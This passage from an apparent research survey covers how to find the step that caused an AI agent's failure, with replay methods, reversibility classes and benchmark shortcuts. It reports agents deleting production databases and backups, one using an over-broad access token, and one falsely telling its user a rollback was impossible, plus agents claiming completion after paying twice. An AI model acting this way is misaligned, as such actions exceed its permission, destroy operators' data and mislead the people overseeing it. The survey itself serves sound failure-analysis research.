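The definition also mattered in another test. Mistral-Small-24B found the labelled step in 41% of the airline runs by Llama-3.1-8B. Its accuracy rose to 85% when the prompt explained that an omission is labelled at the point where the agent gives up. Most of its earlier errors therefore came from using a different definition, not from misreading the runs.

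Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the gain over the best positional rule. They test the rules "always first", "always middle" and "always last", and subtract the accuracy of the best one, $A_{\text{pos}}$, from the accuracy of a method $f$:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Suppose a method finds 70 of 100 labelled steps on a benchmark where always choosing the last step would find 65. Its gain over that rule is 5 percentage points. Another method finds only 30 of 100 on a benchmark where the best rule based on position alone finds 12. Its gain is 18 points, so its score is better evidence that it used the content of the runs.

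They applied this correction to the published Who&When results of RAFFLES, CORRECT, CHIEF and AgenTracer-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B trained on *AgenTracer*'s labels. The best positional rule was "always first" on the short runs, with 15.9%, and "always last" on the long ones, with 12.1%.

| System | Runs | Step accuracy | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | short | 51.6% | +35.7 (+25 to +46) |
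| AgenTracer-8B, given the correct answer | short | 42.9% | +27.0 (+16 to +37) |
| CORRECT | short | 38.1% | +22.2 (+12 to +33) |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | short | 37.3% | +21.4 (+11 to +32) |
| Best original result (2025) | short | 25.4% | +9.5 (−1 to +19) |
| CHIEF | long | 29.3% | +17.2 (+2 to +31) |
| RAFFLES | long | 27.6% | +15.5 (+2 to +29) |
| AgenTracer-8B | long | 20.7% | +8.6 (−5 to +21) |
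| CORRECT | long | 17.2% | +5.1 (−7 to +17) |
| Best original result (2025) | long | 8.6% | −3.4 (−14 to +7) |

RAFFLES, CORRECT and AgenTracer-8B keep a clear advantage on the short runs, but only CHIEF and RAFFLES keep one on the long runs. There are only 58 long runs, so the intervals are wide and a modest advantage could go undetected. Naagarajan and Streif copied the accuracies from the original papers and did not rerun the systems with a common model, so the table's order is not a fair ranking of the methods.

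The choice of rule also matters, since always naming the *second* step is right in 26.0% of the short runs, slightly more than the best original result. The three specialized systems still score well above that.

### What injected errors give away

Besides position, a program can use empty reasoning fields as a shortcut to find the error in some runs. Xu and Gao examined 311 runs from *Who&When Pro* by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. In 310 (99.7%), the injected error was at the last step that contained any written reasoning. The benchmark causes an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and in the ALFAgent runs, the steps after that have no recorded reasoning.

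The errors could also be found from their wording alone. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that scored each step without seeing the task or the rest of the run. It found the labelled step in all 311 ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents. In the smolagents runs, the reasoning almost always continues to the final step, but that step is the error in only 52.1% of runs, so the point where the reasoning stops can't explain this result. Some of these steps may state the mistake openly enough for a reader to notice it without context, and the experiment can't distinguish this from traces left by injecting the error.

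General-purpose models did not seem to use the empty fields. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors and Claude Sonnet 5 found 57.2%. When Xu and Gao filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning, their scores fell by 4.2 and 9.0 percentage points, respectively. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points after the same change. An operator who chose a model by its benchmark score would therefore have picked one that had learned to rely on the empty fields.

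*CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs of *Who&When Pro* because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Shortcuts like these may partly explain that saturation. AgenTracer-8B was also trained partly on injected errors, but its advantage on the short Who&When runs is harder to explain this way, because those runs contain natural failures that people labelled.

The AFTraj benchmark mixes 108 injected errors with 55 failures that arose naturally. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both found the labelled step in 50.3% of these runs, but they succeeded on different ones:

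| Method | Injected errors | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

GPT-4.1 would probably be the better choice for investigating real failures, although the overall scores are identical. Part of the difference may come from the type of task, because every coding failure in AFTraj is injected.

### Benchmark failures and production failures

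Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. Even the naturally occurring failures in Who&When, TraceElephant and TRAIL happened while agents worked on test tasks. Barke and colleagues' set of runs from Microsoft's Flash system is the closest to operational data, but many of those runs are so short that high accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on longer runs.

Benchmarks also exclude cases that an operator would have to handle. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* built its test set from 100 failed tool-use runs but excluded 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only runs that contain a single error. An operator can't filter incidents this way until it has found their causes.

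The correct result is often unknown in production. Without it, the step accuracy of Chen and colleagues' method fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the method used records alone, and from 33.3% to 27.6% when it could rerun the system.

An operator can test a method on its own agents' failures by having people label the step that caused each failure in a sample, then comparing the method's accuracy with that of the best positional rule. The sample needs to be reasonably large. If a method finds 15 of 50 labelled steps, its measured accuracy is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

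## What can be learned when an action cannot be undone?

In the refund run, the shop loses the €8 it overpaid at step 5 if it can't get the money back. The analyst also can't test the step by counterfactual replay on the live system, because every continuation would send real money. Five repairs paying €8 each and five placebos paying €16 each would send the customer another €120.

Either problem can occur without the other. If the payment provider recalls the €16, most of the harm is gone, but the analyst still can't repeat step 2 unless the shop kept a copy of the outdated policy page before overwriting it. Conversely, a shop with a faithful copy of all its systems can test the payout as often as it likes, even though the customer still has the money.

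### Four classes of reversibility

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. They developed the classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the classes apply just as well to mistakes.

| Class | Meaning | Example | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | nothing outside the agent's own history changes | reading a file | steps 1 to 3 |
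| Reversible | another action restores the earlier state exactly | creating a file, which the agent can delete | the draft at step 4 |
| Compensable | no exact inverse exists, but a further action leads to an acceptable state | booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | the e-mail at step 6, if the shop sends a correction |
| Irreversible | no compensation exists, or it costs too much | deleting unique data that has no backup | the payout at step 5, if the shop can't recall it |

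Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", but that word normally means that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket to "closed" is idempotent in that sense even though it changes the ticket, so "no effect on the world" is the clearer name.

An operator can undo a deletion only with a current backup, so the same command can be reversible in one system and irreversible in another. Whether an action can be undone can also change with time, for instance if a payment provider accepts recalls only during the first hour. An operator therefore can't copy a list of irreversible actions from someone else's system.

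### What decides whether lost data comes back

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* measured how much the means available to the operator matter. It compared database engines (programs that store and process data), such as PostgreSQL and MySQL. Each engine held data for an invented online shop, with a production area and a staging area for tests. The study marked every fiftieth production record as protected so that software could detect losses.

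In the first part, scripts rather than models applied 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every row, to four engines. In the second part, six small open-weight models worked on nine engines in 9,468 trials. Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one task, for example, the agent was told to free space immediately because the disk was 95% full, while a backup copy of the orders sat next to the live data.

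After each trial, software compared the engine's data, accounts and settings with their earlier state. To check this comparison, the study inserted known damage on every engine and confirmed that the software found it. A recovery drill then tried whatever undo the engine offered, and only protected records still missing or altered afterwards counted as permanent loss.

Without a backup, 17 of the 21 scripted mistakes permanently destroyed protected data on PostgreSQL, and 18 did so on MySQL. With the minimum backup that the vendors recommend, none did on any of the four engines. These were ideal conditions, because the backup was fresh and nobody had made legitimate changes since. Even so, on MySQL and MariaDB, the restore didn't remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

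The agents' mistakes show how much the engine's default settings matter. The table gives the share of about 432 trials per engine in which protected data was lost:

| Engine | Lost after the agent's run | Still lost after the recovery drill |
|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% |

Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes by default. The drill ran within seconds of the mistake, but an operator who noticed the deletion after ten minutes would have lost the table. The other three engines have no built-in way to undo a deletion once it is final.

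These percentages overstate how much original data disappeared. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss across all nine engines, the loss affected only the backup copy of the orders table, often because the task told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed original records in 4.9% of trials. By default, MySQL also keeps a log of changes that might have allowed recovery on a real server, but the test software had cleared it.

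The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine, with permanent loss ranging from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four main models. None was a frontier model, so the rates are weak evidence about the agents that companies use today. But the study's explanations of why data was recovered on one engine and not on another don't depend on the model, so they are more likely to hold elsewhere. The team that ran the study also develops a database tool.

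Restricting the agent's permissions prevented irreversible loss only where the restriction covered the command that caused it. On Valkey, most losses of original data came from commands that empty a whole database. When agents lacked permission to run those commands, the share of trials with such losses fell from 11.1% to zero. On PostgreSQL, the share stayed at 4.9% because agents could still delete individual rows. In 6 of 36 PostgreSQL trials of the disk-space task, the agent could not empty or delete a table and deleted rows from it instead.

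### The Replit deletion

An agent can also be wrong about whether a loss is permanent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He reported that the agent had deleted the application's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. The database study recounts the case from Lemkin's posts and a post by Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive.

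If the agent had been right that a rollback would not work, the deletion would have been the first unrecoverable step. The rollback worked, so no step in the run made the data unrecoverable. Whether the deletion could be undone depended on the platform, and the only way to find out was to try the rollback. The successful rollback doesn't explain why the agent deleted the database.

The study describes two similar cases from 2026. A coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automated snapshots. Amazon restored the data a day later from a snapshot its support team held internally. At PocketOS, an agent found an access token with overly broad permissions and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups and later changed its software to delay deletions.

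In all three cases, the data survived in a place the agent couldn't reach. An agent may have no information about such backups, so an operator shouldn't rely on its statement about what is recoverable. The operator should ask the provider and attempt a restore into a separate copy, because restoring over the damaged database would destroy evidence of what the agent did.

### Why compensation leaves a different state

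When an action has no exact inverse, an operator can use a compensating action, which makes up for the earlier action without erasing it. The idea comes from 1980s database research on sagas, which are long transactions split into smaller steps. Each step has its own compensating action in case a later step fails.

Yan (2025) explains in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* why file snapshots aren't enough for an agent that uses outside services. Restoring the files can't undo a web request the agent has already sent. If the agent has rented a cloud server, for example, a rollback must also tell the provider to shut the server down, and the operator still pays for the time it ran.

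Suppose the payment provider recalls the wrong refund and the shop pays the correct one. The customer has received €8, as intended. But the ledger contains three transactions instead of one, and the customer has read a message announcing a €16 refund and probably a second one explaining the mistake. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) likewise counts duplicate payments even if the agent later reversed them, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

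An analyst who compared the account balances before the run and after the compensation would see a loss of €8, the same as a correct run would have produced, so the mistake is visible only in the individual transactions.

A compensated state is also a poor starting point for a replay. If the agent restarts there and reads the order, it finds a refund and a recall that didn't exist when it made its original decision. It might choose €8 because it sees that somebody reversed the €16. The analyst would then be testing how the agent reacts to a corrected mistake instead of what caused it.

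### How resuming from a checkpoint repeats a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints so that an agent can continue after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how this can repeat a payment:

1. The software saves a checkpoint, and the agent then transfers $500 to a person called Bob.
2. The agent contacts another service, whose faulty reply makes the agent crash.
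3. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent's history now ends before the transfer, but the bank's records still contain it.
4. The agent transfers $500 again, and Bob has $1,000.

Banks and payment providers guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the caller attaches to each request. The service carries out only one request per reference. If the restored agent makes up a new reference when it repeats a transfer, the bank treats the second transfer as a new order.

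Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent from a checkpoint makes it repeat a payment, using a simulated bank and one model, Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs that resumed from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The researchers attribute this to models rarely producing exactly the same request twice. But the payment reference in this experiment was a random identifier, which would differ on a second attempt anyway, so the result doesn't show how often a restored agent would change the amount or the recipient.

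As a remedy, it suggests having the surrounding software create the reference before the checkpoint and save it. A repeated transfer would then carry the same reference, and the bank would return the result of the first transfer instead of paying again.

A restore can bring back a used approval in the same way. In another test, an agent used a manager's one-time approval to delete a customer's data. After a restore, the agent still held the approval and had no record of using it. Both attempts to use it on a second customer succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

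Zheng and colleagues examined 12 agent frameworks and found reports of related problems in all of them, such as repeated tool calls or outside changes that remained after an undo. They propose logging every irreversible call. If a restored agent made a call with the same meaning as a logged one, the system would return the recorded answer instead of running the call again. A call with a different meaning would need explicit permission. They didn't build or test this system, and it would rely on a language model to decide whether two calls mean the same thing.

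A counterfactual replay has the same weakness, because it also starts from a restored state. The proposed log would supply the payment provider's response for the placebo, in which the agent pays €16 again. It wouldn't have a response for the repair, in which the agent pays €8, because the provider never answered a request for that amount.

Agents can also repeat an action when no state has been restored. If a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request was lost or is still being processed. Sending it again is correct if the first request was lost, but otherwise the agent pays twice. Li tested nine models on six simulated services. When the payment had already gone through and the agent could look it up, the strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the lookup found nothing, and the same models paid twice in 56% of runs.

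Across the faults Li tested, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted idempotency keys. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Slow requests can also mislead an analyst who compares states. In one of Li's scenarios, a payment takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. By then the agent may be two or three steps ahead. The snapshots before and after the payment step would be identical, and the payment would appear in the difference for a later, unrelated step. To trace the payment to the right step, the analyst has to match the payment's reference to the agent's log of requests.

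### When the harm comes before the next check

Restoring a state and repeating the work can repair a run's result without removing the harm. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, measured the result and the harm separately. They ran 32 small tasks, such as processing an order or changing a configuration, three times each. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately altered one of the agent's decisions. Every change to an order left a permanent entry in an audit log, so an agent that changed the wrong order could later correct the order but couldn't remove the entry.

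| Intervention | Final result correct | No unsafe action during the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Repair after the run has failed | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Also interrupting the agent when something looks wrong | 97.9% | 87.5% |
| Also telling the agent which step caused the problem | 100.0% | 87.5% |

Repair after the run fixed almost every result but prevented none of the unsafe actions, while interrupting the agent prevented most of them. In the 12 of 96 runs that were still unsafe, the harmful action had become irreversible before the next monitoring checkpoint. The software correctly identified the causal step in all 72 faulty runs, but this didn't further reduce the number of unsafe runs. Its accuracy was probably perfect because the tasks and the inserted mistakes were simple.

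If a single action did the harm in those 12 runs, more frequent snapshots wouldn't have helped. Only a check before the action could have prevented it, such as requiring approval before the refund shop's payout.

The audit log that made the unsafe actions permanent would also help an investigator. It shows when the agent changed the wrong order, even after the agent has corrected it.

### What an investigator can still test

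Suppose the refund shop has only one snapshot, from before the run, and discovers the mistake two weeks later. The simplest option is to compare that snapshot with the present state to find which records the shop has to repair. But with the two states this far apart, the comparison can't show which step made each change. It also misses anything that somebody has since overwritten and includes changes from two weeks of ordinary business.

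Records kept by outside services can fill some of these gaps. The payment provider's ledger gives the amount, time and reference of each payout. If the agent's log contains the same reference, an investigator can match the payout to a step. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents* that an agent's commitments to the outside world must remain traceable to the internal records that authorized them. They surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from errors in it.

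A ledger can't show why the agent chose an amount. It can also make a duplicate payment look legitimate, because two with different references look like two separate orders. Some services provide little to read. Li modelled a social network on which an agent can publish posts but can't list them afterwards, and an e-mail service whose search takes two minutes to show a sent message.

An analyst can repeat an agent's commands in a copy of the system if the commands were recorded and the starting state can be rebuilt. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* reports a test of this method on 194 trials with data loss on Cassandra and ClickHouse. Software reset the database and repeated the agent's successful commands in their original order. In 193 trials, the difference between the starting and final states was the same as in the original run. In the remaining trial, the results differed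 by one protected record because a deletion was still in progress.

If rerunning the recorded commands reproduces the damage, that is good evidence that they were enough to cause it. The rerun can't show why the agent issued them, because no model is involved. It also leaves out commands that failed, although an error message from one of them may have led the agent to try something more drastic. Commands that depend on the current time can give a different result when rerun.

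To find out why the agent acted as it did, the analyst has to rerun the agent with simulated versions of the outside services. Recorded answers aren't enough, because changing a step leads to new requests that the recording doesn't cover. The simulation has to reproduce the rules of the real service. Li's simulated services handle idempotency keys, show some changes only after a delay, and use an artificial clock so that a slow request takes equally long in every rerun.

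The analyst can use a simulated payment provider to run the repairs and placebos for step 5 without paying anyone. The success rates then apply only to the simulation. The real provider might have rejected the corrected request, or stopped the original one for a reason the simulation leaves out.

The last option is to test only the agent's decision. The analyst restores the visible history from just before the payout, asks the model for its next action, and records the proposed call without carrying it out. Doing this 20 times with the original history and 20 times with the outdated policy replaced by the current one would show whether the policy page influences the amount. The test needs only the complete visible history and the same version of the model, not simulated services or a copy of the database. It can't show what would have happened afterwards, such as whether the agent would have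 noticed a wrong amount and recalled the payment.

In the refund case, the analyst can combine a real replay with a test of the decision. Steps 2 to 4 only read records and create a draft, so the agent can carry them out in a copy of the shop's systems. The analyst supplies the current policy at step 2, lets the agent continue, and stops it when it tries to pay, before any money moves. If the agent tries to pay €8 in nearly every repair and €16 in nearly every placebo, this is strong evidence that opening the outdated policy caused the wrong payout.

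This works because the suspected mistake comes before the first irreversible action. If the agent had paid the right amount and then made a mistake that depended on the provider's reply, the analyst would learn nothing about it by stopping before the payout. The analyst would have to give the agent the original reply and continue from there, which is possible only if somebody saved it.

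## What if the cause is spread over many steps or lies outside the agent?

The replays in the refund case change one step at a time, which is enough there because correcting step 2 makes the run succeed. When a run contains two mistakes that matter, the same test can miss a step that needs fixing or attribute most of the failure to one of them.

### Why testing one step at a time can fail

Two invented variants of the refund run each contain two mistakes. In the *wrong-customer run*, the agent opens the outdated policy and pays the wrong person. Either mistake alone would make the run fail. In the *skipped-check run*, the shop requires the agent to compare the draft with the current policy before paying. The agent opens the outdated policy and skips the check, and the run fails only because the agent did both.

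| What the analyst corrects | Wrong-customer run | Skipped-check run |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | fails | fails |
| only the policy page | fails | succeeds |
| only the other mistake | fails | succeeds |
| both | succeeds | succeeds |

Correcting only one of the two mistakes in the wrong-customer run doesn't prevent the failure, so neither looks like a cause. In the skipped-check run, correcting either one does prevent it, so each looks like the sole cause, and an analyst who tested only the policy page would not learn that the agent skips its checks.

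The table assumes that the uncorrected mistake stays in place. In a real replay, the agent chooses all later steps again and may avoid a later mistake by luck. Suppose it pays the wrong customer in 30% of continuations, or skips the check in 30%. The causal repair score from *ReplayRCA*, which subtracts the placebo's success rate, would then come out as follows:

| Run | Step corrected | Success with correction | Success with placebo | Causal repair |
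|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong customer | policy page | 70% | 0% | +70 |
| Wrong customer | recipient of the payout | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Skipped check | policy page | 100% | 70% | +30 |
| Skipped check | the check | 100% | 0% | +100 |

The two mistakes in each run matter equally, but their scores differ because one comes before the other.

To avoid this, the analyst has to test combinations of corrections. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) looks for every set of corrections that rescues the run and contains no smaller set that would also rescue it. The wrong-customer run has one such set, which corrects both steps, and the skipped-check run has two, which correct one step each.

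Testing every single step and every pair in a run of $n$ steps requires $1 + n + n(n-1)/2$ replays, including one of the unchanged run. That is 29 replays for seven steps and 821 for forty, each with several continuations. Li and colleagues reduce the number by using a graph showing which messages influenced which others. In 90 small simulated workflows, 30 of which needed two corrections together, their method found every correct set with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for trying all singles and pairs. Testing only single events found none of the 30 pairs.

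The method needs a correct version of each message in advance. It also covers only pairs of events that come from different agents and don't influence each other. It therefore gave no answer in 30 further cases where one mistake influenced the other, and it can't be used on a run by a single agent. An analyst studying such a run can still test pairs among a few suspected steps, since three steps require only three single corrections and three paired ones.

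### Sharing the blame between steps

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead gives each step a share of the blame. The shares are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide the result of a joint effort among the participants.

For a set of steps $S$, let $v(S)$ be the probability that the run fails if the steps in $S$ keep their original actions and the agent chooses its actions again at all other steps. A step's share is the average increase in $v(S)$ when that step is added to $S$, taken over all possible orders of adding the steps.

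Suppose that, when the agent chooses again, it opens the outdated policy in 30% of cases and, independently, skips the check in 30%. For the skipped-check run, the probabilities are:

| Original actions kept | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| none | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| policy page | 0.30 |
| skipped check | 0.30 |
| both | 1.00 |

There are two orders. If the analyst adds the policy page first, the probability rises from 0.09 to 0.30. If the skipped check is already in the set, adding the policy page raises it from 0.30 to 1.00. The share of the policy page is therefore

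$$\phi_{\text{policy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.00 - 0.30) = 0.455.$$

The skipped check gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91, the whole difference between 0.09 and 1.00. Using only the larger increase would give 0.70 for each step, or 1.40 in total, which counts part of the effect twice. Shah ran a test with the same structure and total, and the estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third step that had no influence.

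Equal shares don't show what needs repair. The two steps in the wrong-customer run also get equal shares, 0.245 each, although that run needs both corrections and the skipped-check run needs only one. When Li and colleagues took the two steps with the highest Shapley values as the answer, it included more steps than necessary in all 60 cases where one correction would have been enough.

An exact calculation requires reruns for every subset of steps, which means 128 subsets for seven steps and about a trillion for forty. Shah therefore samples random orders of the steps and stops at a preset limit. With 20 orders, five reruns per subset and no reuse of earlier results, a seven-step run would take about 800 reruns. Reusing results would save time but make the estimates look more certain than they are.

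The shares of blame also depend on what replaces the original action. *Causal Agent Replay* lets the same model choose again, so opening a page gets no blame if the refund agent always opens it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) explicitly defines a default action for each replaced step, such as one picked uniformly at random. If the default is to open a random page, opening the outdated policy could get a large share.

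Shah validated the method only on synthetic models with known causes built in, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. There is no evidence yet that the shares are accurate for real agents. For most investigations, testing a few pairs is probably more useful, because it shows directly which corrections work.

### Failures that build up gradually

Sometimes no step or pair stands out because each step makes failure a little more likely. Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time from the start of a task, and 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the time when it continues from the states after steps 1 to 5. No single step adds more than 15 percentage points, and five or ten continuations per state are too few to detect a change that small.

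*Before the Fall* compares each state with the start of the run instead of with the preceding state. It calls the steps up to a given point a prefix, and its method, Delta Minimal Failing Prefixes, measures how much more often the agent fails from the end of a prefix than from the beginning. If $p_k$ is the failure rate after $k$ steps, the comparison is

$$\Delta_k = p_k - p_0.$$

In the invented example, the difference grows from 10 points after step 1 to 70 after step 5. The shortest prefix with a difference of at least 50 points is four steps long, but with a threshold of 30 points it would be three. This search finds a point by which the run was in serious trouble, but step 4 may contain no mistake of its own.

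The study used 120 tasks involving calendars, refunds, files and inventory, with small Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models as agents. It sorted the failures into three groups:

| Result of the replays | 25 natural failures | 50 runs with an injected mild fault |
|---|---|---|
| The failure developed during the run | 13 | 7 |
| The agent already tended to fail from the start | 5 | 20 |
| The replays were too unstable to tell | 7 | 23 |

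The mild faults altered evidence, memory or arguments without directly damaging the state. Only 7 of those 50 runs had a prefix that explained the failure, even though the researchers had put a fault into each one. *Before the Fall* concludes that a replay method should report uncertainty rather than assign a root cause to every failure. That seems right, although a stronger agent might fail less often from the start, so the method could explain more runs.

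*Error Trace Regression* uses the record of a run to estimate the probability that the run will fail. It first learns what successful runs look like and gives each step an anomaly score for how far it departs from them. A statistical model then estimates the probability of failure from this score and the step's number.

The method reached a sensitivity of 0.81 for the root-cause step on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game), GAIA (general research questions) and WebShop (simulated shopping). A baseline that used the model's probabilities for its own output reached 0.47, and evaluating only the final outcome reached 0.23. The median distance from the correct step fell by 4.1 steps.

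Sensitivity measures the share of true root-cause steps that a method finds. It doesn't account for harmless steps the method also flags, so the 0.81 isn't comparable with a step accuracy. Looking for unusual steps can also flag harmless ones and miss harmful ones that are common. For example, if the shop's agent often opens the outdated policy in runs that succeed because both policies give the same refund, opening it won't look unusual. The step number is one of the model's inputs, so the model may learn where errors usually occur in a benchmark. Its results therefore need to be compared with those of a rule based on position alone.

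### Following an error through the steps that used it

A dependency graph helps when a mistake and its visible effect are many steps apart. Each step is a point, and an arrow leads from it to every later step that used its output. In the refund run, arrows lead from the policy page and the order to the draft, and from the draft to the payout. An analyst who starts at the wrong payout can follow the arrows backwards and ignore the steps that don't lead there.

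*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph by first using software to link steps that belong together under the system's rules, such as a tool request and its result. A language model then adds links where one step used content from another. The model uses the graph to select suspicious steps and trace where their errors came from and what they affected.

In one of their examples, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. Three steps are connected:

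1. At step 12, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings. The table is correct and lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place.
2. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings. It leaves out *Demon Slayer* and puts *Wonder Woman 1984*, the next film in the table, in the top ten.
3. At step 19, the team answers that five films appear in both lists. The correct number is six.

The wrong answer at step 19 depends on steps 12 and 16. Comparing what step 16 received with what it produced shows that the error began at step 16, although following the arrows back as far as possible would lead to step 12. In the refund run, the draft at step 4 follows correctly from the page the agent opened at step 2, so step 4 did not introduce the error. A dependency graph shows which steps to compare, and the comparison shows where correct inputs first led to a wrong output.

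*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* presents CHIEF, a method that applies this rule at several levels of a run. It divides the task into subtasks, describes what each should achieve, and checks the subtasks from last to first. Within a suspicious subtask, it examines the agents and then their steps. It rules out an error as the cause if a later step returned the run to a valid state.

In FALAT, Rafi and colleagues label the connections between steps. A later step can build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or be unrelated to it. Some steps are dead ends because no later step uses their output. These labels let the method discard errors that the agents corrected or that never reached the answer. FALAT then keeps the three strongest candidates and assesses whether correcting each one would produce the expected result.

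All three methods rely on a language model's reading of the transcript and don't run the corrections they consider. Missing connections between steps are another risk. When Li and colleagues hid 10% of the connections from their own method, the share of cases it solved completely fell from 100% to 55%. State differences could supply some of the missing connections. If step 4 writes a row and step 5 reads it, the database record shows the link even if it doesn't appear in the transcript.

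### Mistakes left over from earlier runs

Searching for the first wrong change assumes that the run began in a correct state. But an earlier agent, or an earlier session of the same agent, may have left something wrong or unfinished. In that case, the first snapshot already contains the problem, and every step of the failed run may be reasonable.

In *ChainSWE*, Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) measured how much inherited state matters in software repair. They arranged 304 bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of related bugs. Seven models repaired each bug both in a project that already contained the correct repairs of all the earlier bugs and in one that contained whatever changes the agent had made before.

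The average success rate per bug was 58.9% with correct earlier repairs and 36.5% with the agent's own. The gap widened along the chain, as the results for GPT-5.5 show:

| Place of the bug in the chain | Correct earlier repairs | The agent's own earlier repairs |
|---|---|---|
| first | 61.2% | 62.5% |
| second | 70.4% | 40.5% |
| third | 75.9% | 28.2% |

The later bugs weren't harder in themselves, since the agents' success rate rose along the chain when the earlier repairs were correct. Letting the agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next made little difference, raising the average only from 36.5% to 36.9%.

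Comparing the two conditions is a counterfactual test that replaces the starting state rather than a step. In the simplest of the three agent configurations, 318 of 663 failures on the second and third bugs (48%) became successes when the agent started from correct earlier repairs. Jin and colleagues attribute these failures to the chain. Some may be due to chance, so an analyst would have to repeat both conditions several times to check.

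When the researchers could trace a failure to one file, the earlier repair had usually changed too little, and such omissions outnumbered excessive edits by about nine to one. In a project called MONAI, the correct repair changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. A later test failed even though the agent had edited the right file correctly. Such an omission isn't always the agent's fault, because some bug reports leave out changes that later tests require.

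The refund failure may have begun in the same way. If somebody published the current policy and forgot to remove the old page, the shop's knowledge base contained an unfinished change long before the customer complained. The snapshots of the refund run would show no change to that page, so the analyst would need the knowledge base's edit history to find out when the new page appeared and who left the old one in place.

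### Faults in the environment

The systems around an agent can also fail during the run. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faults in the model, the software that runs it, the environment and the program that grades the result. It describes a case in which the agent's transcript led to the wrong conclusion.

The agent had to schedule an event, e-mail a friend about it, and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. It sent the e-mail and called a tool that waits 180 seconds for notifications. No reply arrived, and the agent finished. The tool had returned after about three real seconds, so the model that diagnosed the run concluded that the agent had given up too early.

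When instructed to look for unread evidence, the diagnosing model opened a configuration file and the agent's console log. These showed that the environment used a simulated clock. The agent had waited the full 180 simulated seconds, and the environment had delivered nothing. The model changed its diagnosis to a fault in the environment, which matched the human label.

Raj and colleagues tested this kind of repeated search on 50 failures with long records. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's diagnosis score from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking the model only to reconsider its answer gave 0.479. The search also increased the share of available records the model had inspected from 70.5% to 98.5%. With GPT-5.5, however, reconsidering worked just as well as searching. On short runs, where little remained unread, further searching often made the diagnosis worse. The advice to keep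 searching therefore applies to large records, such as those from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, where investigators also needed several passes.

When the environment fails, the agent's response can still be part of the cause. *Tracing What Agents Change When Required Information Is Missing* describes APIFault, a test that makes a necessary lookup fail in simulated airline tasks and then tracks what the agent changes. Some agents still completed the task, but wrote data without visible support. If the shop's knowledge base were down and the agent guessed a rate of 20%, the wrong refund would depend on both the outage and the guess. As in the skipped-check run, fixing either one would prevent the failure. Policies that made agents stop, hand over to a person or check again reduced unsupported writes, but left more work for people.

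### Is there always one step to find?

The cases above suggest that asking for *the* step responsible is often the wrong question. When any one of several corrections would have prevented the failure, choosing the earliest is only a convention. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* gives an example in which a requirement of a five-minute walk gets lost between a coordinating agent at step 14 and a web-browsing agent at step 16, and it is unclear whether the coordinator passed the requirement on badly or the web agent ignored it. Benchmarks have begun to allow for this ambiguity. Deng and colleagues note that *Who&When Pro* accepts more than one answer for some runs.

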